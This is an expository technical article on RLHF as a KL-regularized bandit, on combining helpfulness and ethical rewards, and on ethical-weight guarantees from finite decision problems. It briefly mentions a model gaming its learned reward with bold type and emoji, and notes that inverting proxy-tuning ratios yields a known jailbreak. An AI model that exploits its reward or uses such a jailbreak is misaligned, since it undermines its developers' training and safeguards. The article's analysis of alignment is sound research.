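# RLHF as a KL-regularized contextual bandit, and what multi-objective guarantees mean in it

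## RLHF as a one-step choice with a penalty for leaving the starting model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it beside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

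Theorists usually study RLHF in a simplified form, in which the model receives one prompt, gives one whole response, and is scored on that response, with a penalty for drifting from the model that training began with. This form is simple enough to solve exactly, even with several scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, which makes it useful for re-examining some older results. Researchers working on ethical agents had proved that, in decision problems with finitely many states, certain ways of combining an ethical reward with a task reward guarantee ethical behaviour. A language model under RLHF is a different kind of agent, and whether those proofs apply to it depends on details of the set-up.

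### From comparisons to a reward

A *prompt* x is the text a user sends, and a *response* y is the complete answer. The *policy* π, here the language model, gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). The *reference model* π_ref is the model before RLHF, normally after instruction tuning.

The RLHF procedure follows the pattern of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations of good answers. For another 33,000 prompts, hired labelers ranked between four and nine responses each. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The final stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels. Instead, a *reward model* r(x, y), trained on the rankings, scored the responses.

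Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response a hidden score and makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

With a gap of 0, people pick each response half the time. With a gap of 1, they pick the better response about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. The developer trains the reward model to give scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the comparisons.

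The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so a score of −5 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, so they shifted the scores until the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0. The choice of zero matters later for any guarantee that harmlessness will not fall below a given level.

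The scores also rest on noisy human judgments. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Most theory avoids this problem by assuming that a true reward exists and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) makes this assumption, with true rewards between 0 and 1.

### The objective

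RLHF in its standard form looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E_x [ E_{y∼π(·|x)} r(x, y) − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ].

The outer average E_x runs over prompts, and the inner one runs over the responses that the policy gives to each prompt. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

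It is zero when the two models agree on the prompt and positive otherwise. The developer sets β, a positive number, which fixes how much reward a given departure from the reference model must bring in to be worthwhile. (Symbols vary between papers. Xiong and colleagues write η for β, and others write η for 1/β.)

The divergence is infinite for any policy that gives a response the reference model never gives, so no reward can offset the penalty. Dropping a response that the reference model sometimes gives adds only a finite penalty.

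A small example shows the trade-off between reward and penalty. Suppose β is 1 and a prompt has two possible responses, a careless one with reward 0 and a careful one with reward 2. The reference model gives the careful one 10% of the time. Keeping the reference model gives an average reward of 0.2 with no penalty. A model that always gives the careful response gets a reward of 2, but its penalty is log 10, about 2.3, so its net value is −0.3. The best policy gives the careful response about 45% of the time, for a reward of 0.90, a penalty of 0.41 and a net value of 0.49. Halving β raises that share to about 86%.

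Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to keep training from over-exploiting the reward model, which is only a proxy for what people want. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that fills its answers with bold type and emoji because they happen to raise the learned reward. Xiong and colleagues note that the policy that maximises a "safety reward" alone tends to avoid answering anything.

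Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, argues that the penalty would be necessary even with a perfect reward. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or splits it among several that tie. A language model with only one answer per prompt is undesirable, however good the answer. Korbak concludes that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame, and that fine-tuning is better understood as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The objective is the same under both descriptions, so the mathematics doesn't depend on which one is right.

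### One choice per prompt

A *contextual bandit* is a decision problem with one choice per round. In Zhao and colleagues' definition, the agent sees a context drawn from a fixed distribution, picks an action, and receives a reward that depends on both. The action does not affect which context comes next.

RLHF fits this definition if the whole response counts as a single action. Ouyang and colleagues described a "bandit environment" in which a random customer prompt appears, the model responds, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends. Xiong and colleagues built a formal theory on that description and called the setting a reverse-KL-regularized contextual bandit. The divergence is "reverse" because it averages over the trained model's responses rather than the reference model's.

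A language model writes its response in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. One could treat each token as an action and the text so far as the situation in which the model acts. This differs little from treating the whole response as one action, because adding a token to a text has a perfectly predictable result and the score applies to the finished response. *REBEL* (2024), a paper on a simpler RLHF algorithm, treats the entire sequence as one "arm" of the bandit and notes that the number of arms grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the token-by-token penalty that Ouyang and colleagues applied adds up to a penalty on the whole response.

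The older guarantees are for a richer setting, the *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward at every step, with later rewards usually counting for less. Each action brings a reward now and also moves the agent to a state with better or worse prospects. Planning methods such as value iteration handle this second effect by calculating each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, and repeating the calculation until the values settle.

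In the bandit, a response doesn't affect what comes next, so value iteration is unnecessary. Each prompt becomes a separate problem, and one can find the best distribution of responses to a question about tax law without considering questions about poetry. This is true of an ideal policy, which can assign any probabilities to the responses for each prompt. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training that improves one answer can make another worse. The one-step model also doesn't fit agents that act over many turns, because their responses do affect what comes next. Lambert notes that one can model those as problems with a longer horizon.

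A finite MDP with a single reward and no penalty always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it picks one action per state. With the penalty, the optimal policy is random, as in the example with the careful and careless responses. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that, for bounded rewards, every policy that can be optimal has the same *support* as the reference model, meaning that both give more than zero probability to exactly the same responses. The optimal policy is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by the rewards, so it is random wherever the reference model is.

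### Several rewards at once

Developers usually judge answers by more than one criterion. In Nvidia's HelpSteer project, which Zhao and colleagues cite, human raters score each response separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. With m criteria, the reward becomes a vector (r₁, …, r_m), and each policy has a vector of values, one average reward per criterion. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) gives the standard definitions for the sequential version of this problem, the multi-objective MDP.

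Value vectors can't always be ranked from best to worst, because one policy can be more helpful but less harmless than another. *Pareto dominance* gives a partial ranking, in which one policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy dominates it, and the value vectors of all such policies make up the *Pareto front*.

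*Linear weighting*, or linear scalarization, turns the vector back into one number by means of a weighted sum, r_w = w₁r₁ + … + w_m r_m. Take a prompt with three possible responses, scored for helpfulness and harmlessness:

A = (9, 2), B = (5, 8), C = (4, 6).

A and B are Pareto-optimal, but C is not, because B scores higher on both objectives. If the two weights sum to 1, a helpfulness weight above 0.6 selects A and one below 0.6 selects B.

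No set of positive weights selects C, because any policy that dominates C has a higher weighted sum. By the same argument, a policy that maximises a weighted sum with positive weights must be Pareto-optimal. The converse, that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum, depends on whether policies may randomise.

*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) states that in MDPs, maximising a fixed weighted sum of objectives is ordinary reinforcement learning with that sum as the reward. The same holds in the bandit, where r_w replaces r in the objective. But training on r_w commits the model to one set of weights. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that when the penalty is light, a model trained for one weighting concentrates on the responses that are best under it, which can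 make it perform worse under different weights.

The combined reward for ethical agents is usually written r_task + w_e r_ethical, where the task reward has a fixed weight of 1 and the *ethical weight* w_e varies. In an MDP without a penalty, this form is interchangeable with weights that sum to 1, since multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged. With the KL penalty, the two forms are not quite interchangeable, because doubling every weight has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. A value of w_e is therefore hard to interpret without knowing β.

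### What "guarantee" can mean

In the strictest sense, a *hard guarantee* means that a forbidden response has probability exactly zero. Korbak gives the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise behave as before. The policy that meets this requirement is the reference model with the probability of every response containing a curse set to zero and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1.

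A weaker guarantee limits the average violation. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) presents MOPO, an algorithm that maximises one primary objective subject to lower bounds on the others. Its support so far is experimental, with a rigorous theoretical analysis left to future work. A limit on the average does not distinguish a model that breaks a rule at random in 1% of its responses from one that behaves perfectly on 99 prompts and breaks the rule every time on the hundredth. A lower bound on a learned score also needs a fixed zero, which Bradley-Terry scores do not have until someone chooses one.

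Pareto optimality is also a guarantee, but of efficiency, meaning that the policy gives up helpfulness only in exchange for a gain on another objective. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proves results of this kind for policies that come from linear weighting when the rewards come from preference data. A Pareto-optimal response can still be harmful. Response A in the example above is Pareto-optimal with a harmlessness score of 2 out of a possible 8, because nothing else is as helpful. A model that answers every prompt with a blank line may never violate a rule, but it is not Pareto-optimal, because a polite refusal that suggests somewhere else to look would dominate it.

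Whether the penalised optimum is Pareto-optimal depends on whether the objectives include the KL penalty. If the reference model sometimes gives response C, so does the penalised optimum, and shifting that probability from C to B would improve both average rewards, so the optimum is not Pareto-optimal for the rewards alone. It is Pareto-optimal if each objective is defined as its average reward minus the same KL penalty. Anyone who claims that RLHF reaches the Pareto front therefore has to specify which objectives they mean.

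In a finite MDP without a penalty, if the agent can avoid the violation, a single policy can be deterministic, never commit the violation, and waste nothing. The bandit has no planning problem, but its optimal policy gives some probability to every response the reference model might have given. Which of these three guarantees still hold in the bandit, and for what choice of weights?

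## What was proved for ethical agents in finite decision problems

The older guarantees come from machine ethics, which studies how to build agents that follow moral norms while doing some other job. The weighted reward r_task + w_e r_ethical was already common there, but if w_e is too small, breaking the rules yields more total reward than following them. In 2021 Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, gave what they believed to be the first proof that some weight is large enough to prevent this. The proof covers MDPs with finitely many states and actions.

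### Ethical policies and the ethical weight

An *ethical multi-objective MDP* has three rewards. R₀ is for the agent's own task. The normative reward R_N is zero or negative and penalizes violations of norms. The evaluative reward R_E is zero or positive and is given for praiseworthy acts. Every policy therefore has three values, V₀, V_N and V_E, which are the expected totals of the three rewards under that policy.

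An *ethical policy* achieves both the highest possible V_N and the highest possible V_E, so good deeds cannot make up for violations. An *ethical-optimal policy* has the highest task value V₀ among the ethical policies, which means no amount of task reward can compensate for an ethical shortfall.

*Ethical embedding* means choosing weights that turn the three rewards into one, in such a way that every optimal policy for the combined reward is ethical-optimal. The word "every" matters because a learning agent may end up with any of the policies that tie for first place. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove the following theorem:

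If at least one ethical policy exists, there is a finite weight w_e > 0 such that every optimal policy for R₀ + w_e(R_N + R_E) is ethical-optimal.

The theorem requires an ethical policy to exist, but one may not exist when moral demands conflict. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the river and drown unless the robot rescues them, and the robot can knock people off the bridge by bumping into them. Suppose it can reach a drowning person only by pushing someone else into the water. If R_N punishes the push and R_E rewards the rescue, no policy can have the best value on both, so no ethical policy exists and the theorem doesn't apply. A large w_e would still produce some behaviour, but whether the robot pushes would depend on the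 sizes of the penalty and reward that the designer happened to choose.

When an agent cannot avoid breaking norms, a policy that breaks them as little as possible can still count as ethical under the 2021 definition. But Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, require V_N to be exactly zero, so such an agent has no ethical policy.

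### Why a finite weight is enough

Let V_e stand for V_N + V_E, let π* be an ethical-optimal policy, and let ρ be any unethical one. Then π* beats ρ on the combined reward when

V₀(π*) + w_e V_e(π*) > V₀(ρ) + w_e V_e(ρ),

which rearranges to

w_e > [V₀(ρ) − V₀(π*)] / [V_e(π*) − V_e(ρ)].

The numerator is the task reward the agent gains by being unethical, and the denominator is the ethical value it loses. The denominator is always positive, because π* has the highest ethical value and ρ does not. Each unethical policy therefore has a finite weight above which it scores lower than π*.

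The last step is to find one weight that works against all unethical policies. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, there are 4^10, or about a million. The largest of finitely many finite ratios is finite, so any weight above it makes every unethical deterministic policy suboptimal. *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) gives the full argument. Randomised policies add no new cases, because the value of a randomised policy is an average of the values of deterministic ones. If all the optimal deterministic policies are ethical, so is every optimal policy that mixes them.

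Suppose a delivery robot has three policies, each with a task value and an ethical value. Rushing gets (10, −1) because the robot knocks over one person per trip on average. Hurrying gets (8, −0.2), with a collision on one trip in five. Walking gets (6, 0) and is the only ethical policy. The task value gained over walking, divided by the ethical value lost, is (10 − 6)/1 = 4 for rushing and (8 − 6)/0.2 = 10 for hurrying, so the weight on ethical value must exceed 10 to make walking optimal.

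| Ethical weight | Rush | Hurry | Walk | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 7.6 | 6 | Rush |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | Hurry |
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 | Hurry and walk tie |
| 12 | −2 | 5.6 | 6 | Walk |

Hurrying is harder to rule out than rushing, even though rushing is the worst behaviour. Rushing stops being the best policy at a weight of 2.5, and hurrying only at 10, because hurrying gains a fair amount of task reward for a small ethical loss. If hurrying caused a collision on only one trip in fifty, with the same task value, the weight would have to exceed 100 to rule it out.

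The proof can fail when there are infinitely many deterministic policies. Suppose the robot could choose any speed a between 0 and 1, for a task reward of √a and an ethical reward of −a. Only a speed of 0 is ethical. The ratio for speed a is √a/a, or 1/√a, which grows without limit as a approaches 0, so no weight exceeds all the ratios. The best speed is 0.0025 with a weight of 10 and 0.000025 with a weight of 100, but no weight makes it 0.

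A robot that randomises also has infinitely many policies, but they don't cause this problem. If it hurries with probability p and otherwise walks, it gains 2p in task value and loses 0.2p in ethical value, so the ratio of gain to loss stays at 10 however small p is. The KL penalty does not change in proportion to p, so the finite-weight theorem fails in RLHF.

### How to compute the weight

Nobody would list a million policies to find the largest ratio. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use *convex hull value iteration*, a planning method that Barrett and Narayanan published in 2008. Where ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state, this method stores a set of value vectors, one for each policy that would be best under some weighting. It works as follows:

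1. Give every state a set that contains only the zero vector.
2. For each action in a state, take the sets of the states that could come next, average their vectors according to the probabilities of those states, discount the result, and add the action's own reward vector. If the possible next states hold several vectors each, do this for every combination.
3. Pool the vectors from all the actions in the state, and delete any vector that is not best under some weighting.
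4. Repeat the second and third steps until the sets settle.

In one update without discounting, suppose an action gives a task reward of −1 and leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. X has the vectors (4, 0) and (8, −2), and Y has only (2, 0). Averaging each vector from X with the one from Y and adding the action's reward gives (2, 0) and (4, −1). Suppose another action in the same state gives (3, −0.8). That vector beats (2, 0) only if the ethical weight is below 1.25, and it beats (4, −1) only if the weight is above 5, so it is never the best and the method deletes it.

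Once the sets stop changing, the designer can calculate the weight from the set at the starting state. The vector with the highest ethical value in that set belongs to the ethical-optimal policy. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that the designer needs to compare it only with the vector that has the next-highest ethical value, and set w_e just above the weight at which the two tie. For the delivery robot, comparing walking with hurrying gives 10, as before.

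The deletions must come before this comparison. Suppose that the robot can also take a detour, with a value of (6.5, −0.1). Among all four policies, the detour is the most ethical after walking, and the two tie at a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. At a weight of 7, walking beats the detour, but the robot would still hurry, because hurrying scores 6.6 and walking scores 6. The method avoids setting the weight too low because it has already deleted the detour, which is not the best policy under any weighting.

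Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tried the whole procedure on a small grid world that they call the Public Civility Game. Garbage blocks an agent's path. The agent can throw the garbage aside, which may hit a passer-by, or push it to a wastebasket, which takes longer. Reaching the goal earns 20 points and every other step costs 1. Hitting the passer-by costs 10 ethical points, and using the wastebasket earns 10. Three policies survive the deletions:

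| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Best when w_e is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage aside | 4.67 | −5 | below 0.52 |
| Avoids hitting the passer-by | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.7 |
| Takes the garbage to the wastebasket | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

They set the weight to 0.71 and trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. Within 1,500 episodes its values settled at 0.59 and 2.4, exactly the values of the ethical policy. However, the game is tiny, and they describe it as far from realistic.

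Convex hull value iteration takes on the order of n log n times as long as ordinary value iteration, where n is the number of policies on the hull. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues reduce this time by considering only weights of the form (1, w_e). The larger limitation is that the designer must know every reward and every transition probability. The calculation that produces the weight also produces the ethical-optimal policy, so such a designer doesn't really need the weight. It is useful when someone else's agent will do the learning and the designer controls only the rewards.

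The same group has since extended the approach. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) applies it to several agents that learn together. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) combines it with linear programming to handle several moral values in an order of priority. In the latter paper's example, an autonomous vehicle learns different behaviour depending on how the designer ranks safety, comfort and getting to the destination.

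### What a weighted sum can and cannot reach

The detour is Pareto-optimal if the robot has to pick one of its four policies and stick to it, because rushing and hurrying are less ethical and walking earns less task reward. But no ethical weight selects the detour.

If one plots the policies by task value and ethical value, maximizing a weighted sum of the two selects points on the outer edge of the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the *convex hull* is the set of policies that are optimal for at least one set of weights. Rushing, hurrying and walking are in this set, but the detour lies inside the line from hurrying to walking, so no weights make it optimal.

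If the robot can randomise, the detour is no longer Pareto-optimal. Suppose it tosses a coin before each trip, hurrying on heads and walking on tails. Its average value is then (7, −0.1), which has the same ethical value as the detour and a higher task value. More generally, in a finite MDP that allows randomised policies, every Pareto-optimal value vector is optimal for some set of weights.

However, the coin-tossing policy is optimal only at a weight of exactly 10, where it ties with hurrying, walking and every other mixture of the two, so no weight makes it the only optimal policy. A learner with a weight of 10 could settle on any of them. With a weight slightly below 10 it will always hurry, and with one slightly above 10 it will always walk.

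A designer doesn't need to store mixtures of policies, because they can be produced by tossing coins. A *convex coverage set* is a part of the convex hull that contains at least one optimal policy for every set of weights. Rushing, hurrying and walking form such a set for the robot. In their 2013 survey of multi-objective sequential decision-making, Roijers and colleagues explain that a convex coverage set of deterministic policies is enough whenever the user's preferences are linear. It is also enough for non-linear preferences over average values, as long as more of each objective is never worse and randomised policies are acceptable. If the user has non-linear preferences and requires a deterministic policy, the designer needs the larger Pareto set, which includes policies like the detour.

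Whether a coin toss is acceptable depends on the application. Hayes and colleagues, in their practical guide to the field, recommend starting from what the user values and which policies are allowed, rather than from a weighted sum. A user who cares how each trip turns out may reject a mixture with an excellent average, and a weighted sum of average rewards cannot represent that preference.

### The assumptions behind the theorem

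The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, as well as the existence of an ethical policy. RLHF can meet the finiteness requirement in principle, since a length limit makes the number of possible responses finite. But that number is far too large for convex hull value iteration, so the theorem would establish that a weight exists without giving a practical way to find it.

The theorem also assumes that the ethical reward is correct. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues treat choosing that reward as a separate problem, and assume in their 2021 papers that it has already been solved. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) addresses one part of that problem, deciding when to punish the agent. Her system describes the current situation and the applicable norms in a formal logic, and a theorem prover checks whether the agent's action is forbidden.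 If it is, the agent gets a fixed punishment. This approach can handle rules with exceptions, such as a ban on driving through a red light that still permits a right turn when it is safe.

Neufeld proves that the size of the punishment doesn't affect which policies are ethical, and concludes that its value is irrelevant. It is irrelevant to the definition of an ethical policy, but it affects how large a weight the ethical rewards need. Cutting every ethical reward to a tenth makes the required weight ten times as large. In the 2022 version of the Public Civility Game, for example, the ethical rewards are a tenth of the earlier ones, so the threshold for the weight is 7 instead of 0.7.

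Neufeld also tests a *lexicographic* method, which doesn't need the weight. In each state, the agent keeps only the actions with the highest ethical value and picks the one among them with the highest task value. With exact values, this also yields an ethical-optimal policy whenever an ethical policy exists.

Her experiments also test the assumption of exact optimisation. She trained agents for 9,000 games on a small version of Pac-Man in which a norm of benevolence forbids eating the ghost, although eating it earns 200 points. An ordinary agent ate 0.85 ghosts per game, while the weighted-sum and lexicographic agents both ate 0.14. The theorem guarantees zero if zero is possible. It nearly was, because the same agents ate only 0.001 ghosts per game when a supervisor blocked forbidden moves as they played. Too small a weight can't explain the remaining violations, since the lexicographic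 agent has no weight and learned the same policy. More likely, training had not found the optimal policy, and the theorem covers only optimal policies.

In a larger maze, Neufeld replaced the table of values with an approximation based on a few features of the game. The weighted-sum agent still ate a ghost about once every thirty games. The lexicographic agent broke no norms, but only because it stayed where it started. When Neufeld changed the norms so that Pac-Man could eat the blue ghost but not the orange one, the weighted-sum agent still avoided both, because its features didn't distinguish the ghosts by colour. The theorem assumes that a policy can choose its action in each state independently of its actions in other states, which an agent that shares features or parameters across states cannot do.

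Finally, the theorem requires that the agent maximise only the weighted rewards. The proof compares only deterministic policies, which is not enough under a KL penalty because the optimal policy is then stochastic.

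## The exact solution: a weighted sum of rewards reweights the reference model

The delivery robot's designer had to plan over states to find the best policy. In the one-step form of RLHF, a formula gives the best policy directly. For weights w = (w₁, …, w_m) and rewards r = (r₁, …, r_m), it is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(w·r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where w·r is the weighted sum of the rewards. Z(x) is the *normalising constant*, which makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to 1:

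Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(w·r(x, y) / β).

This operation is called *exponential tilting*. It multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, call the solution well known and cite work from 2008 for it. (They print it without β in the exponent, which is right only when β is 1.)

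Suppose a user asks how to get into his sister's email account, and the model can comply by explaining how to guess her password, redirect him by suggesting that he ask her, or refuse. The reference model gives these responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their helpfulness scores are 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1 and helpfulness as the only reward, tilting multiplies these probabilities by e², e and 1, which gives 3.695, 0.815 and 0.2. Dividing by their sum, 4.710, gives 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042. Training for helpfulness alone raises the chance of compliance from 50% to 78%.

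### Why the formula is right

Write R(y) for the weighted reward and leave out the prompt. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

R(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

Now substitute this into the RLHF objective for a single prompt:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [ R(y) − β log (π(y) / π_ref(y)) ]

= Σ_y π(y) [ β log (π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z − β log (π(y) / π_ref(y)) ]

= β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

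The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy, and its value is β log Z. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives this argument and credits it to the paper that introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning step.

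The last line also gives a ranking of suboptimal policies, since each falls short of the best value by β times its divergence from π*. Maximising the penalised reward therefore means matching the target distribution π*, and Korbak shows that RLHF is one of a broader family of distribution-matching methods.

When the network cannot represent π* exactly, the optimal policy for RLHF is the representable one with the smallest divergence from π*, and it can be quite different from π*. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives an example with three responses that are equally likely under the reference model, rewards of 12, 12 and 0, and β = 1. The exact optimum splits almost all its probability evenly between the first two. Now suppose the model can only represent policies in which the third response's log-ratio to the reference is halfway between those of the other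 two, which can differ by at most 4. The best such policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.867, 0.016 and 0.117, or the same with the first two swapped. One of the two best responses is then less likely than the response with zero reward.

### A second reward is a second tilt

Now add an ethical reward of −1 for compliance and 0 for the other two responses, with an ethical weight of 2. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the developer can apply the two rewards one after the other:

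π_ref(y) exp([r₁(y) + w r₂(y)] / β) = π_ref(y) exp(r₁(y) / β) × exp(w r₂(y) / β).

The first two factors on the right, once normalized, give π₁, the optimal policy for helpfulness alone. The ethical reward then reweights π₁ just as the helpfulness reward reweighted the reference model.

| | Comply | Redirect | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Helpfulness reward | 2 | 1 | 0 |
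| Ethical reward | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability after tilting by helpfulness | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 |
| Probability after also tilting by ethics, weight 2 | 0.330 | 0.538 | 0.132 |

Applying both rewards at once gives the same answer. The combined rewards are 2 − 2 = 0 for complying, 1 for redirecting and 0 for refusing, so before normalization only the probability of redirecting changes, from 0.3 to 0.815. Dividing 0.5, 0.815 and 0.2 by their sum gives the last row of the table. A larger ethical weight would make complying even less likely, but its probability would never reach zero.

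The equivalence holds for the whole objective as well as for its optimum. Applying the derivation above to r₁ alone gives

E[r₁ + w r₂] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z₁ + E[w r₂] − β KL(π ‖ π₁),

where the averages are over responses from π and Z₁ is the normalising constant for helpfulness. The two objectives differ by a constant, so they rank all policies identically. Anything proved for one reward and an arbitrary reference model therefore also holds for an ethical reward added to a task reward, with the helpful model as the reference.

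The developer has to replace π_ref with π₁ as the reference model between the two stages. If the second stage starts from π₁ but still penalises departures from π_ref, its optimum is (0.119, 0.528, 0.352), the same as for the ethical reward alone. The objective does not depend on where training starts, so fully optimising the second stage removes the effect of the first.

A tilt learned on one model can also be applied to another. Dividing a tuned model's probabilities by those of its untuned version gives exp(r/β), up to a constant, where r is the reward that the tuning implicitly maximised. *Proxy-tuning* computes this ratio from the tuned and untuned versions of a small model, then multiplies a larger model's probabilities by it, without training the larger one. Shi and colleagues point out that the formula justifies this, assuming fine-tuning behaves like RLHF with a KL penalty. They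 also note that inverting the ratio gives a known jailbreaking method.

### Only the ratio of weight to β matters

Doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β because the weights and β enter the formula only through w/β. If the task weight stays at 1, changing β changes the strength of both rewards. With the ethical weight still at 2, the example gives these results:

| β | Comply | Redirect | Refuse |
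|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.419 | 0.414 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.330 | 0.538 | 0.132 |
| 0.5 | 0.171 | 0.760 | 0.069 |

The probability of the unethical response falls by more than half from the first row to the last, although the ethical weight is the same in every row.

Because β acts only as an exponent, one can change it after training. *Decoding-time realignment* takes the ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the reference model's, raises it to the power β/β′, and multiplies the result by the reference probabilities. Rescaled to sum to 1, these products give the optimal policy for a penalty of strength β′. In the example, squaring the ratios for β = 1 and then multiplying and rescaling in the same way gives the row for β = 0.5.

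Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy, because it multiplies Z(x) and every term in it by the same factor. The arbitrary zero point of Bradley-Terry scores therefore doesn't matter here. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) uses this freedom to give several rewards a common baseline. It subtracts β log Z(x) from each reward, with Z(x) calculated for that reward alone, so that the best achievable penalised value is always 0. With fixed weights, this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Dividing a reward by its standard deviation, another common way of normalising, changes the policy because it rescales that reward's weight.

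### Mixing models trained on one reward each

Suppose a developer has already trained one model per reward, all with the same β and reference model, so that π_i is proportional to π_ref exp(r_i/β). Raise each model's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiply them together. If the weights sum to 1, the powers of π_ref combine into a single π_ref, and

π₁(y)^w₁ × … × π_m(y)^w_m ∝ π_ref(y) exp(w·r(y) / β).

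After rescaling, this is a *geometric mixture* of the single-reward models, and it is exactly the optimal policy for the weighted sum. (If the weights don't sum to 1, the product needs an extra factor of π_ref to the power 1 minus their sum.)

In the email example, the helpfulness model is (0.784, 0.173, 0.042) and a model trained on the ethical reward with a weight of 1 is (0.269, 0.439, 0.292). Mixing them with weights of 1/3 and 2/3 gives (0.447, 0.374, 0.179). These weights are a third of 1 and 2, so the result is the policy for weights of 1 and 2 with β = 3. Its compliance probability is higher than the earlier policy's 0.330 because it stays closer to the reference model.

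The robot reached its intermediate trade-offs by choosing at random between two policies. Here, choosing the helpfulness model with probability 1/3 and the ethical model otherwise would give the distribution (0.441, 0.350, 0.209), which is not optimal under the KL penalty.

Shi and colleagues build a method called *multi-objective decoding* on the geometric mixture. It needs only one training run per objective, and the weights don't have to be chosen until the model is in use. Wang and colleagues later derived the same mixture and recommend choosing the weights by optimisation when nobody can specify them in advance.

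The method depends on the KL penalty. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has four responses and no penalty. The first reward is (1, −1, 0, ½) and the second is (−1, 1, 0, ½). The best policy for the first reward always picks the first response, the best for the second always picks the second, and the best for an equal weighting picks the fourth. Swapping the scores of the third and fourth responses leaves both single-reward policies unchanged but makes the third response the best compromise, so the two policies alone don't determine the best compromise. With the KL penalty, each model gives every response some probability, and dividing that probability by the reference model's shows how the response scored relative to the others.

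They prove a general version of this result for penalties that are not *barrier functions*, which are penalties whose slope becomes infinite as a response's probability approaches zero. Total variation and the chi-squared divergence are not barrier functions, because their slopes stay finite. With any such penalty, every way of combining the single-reward models can be arbitrarily far from optimal on some problem. The KL penalty is a barrier function.

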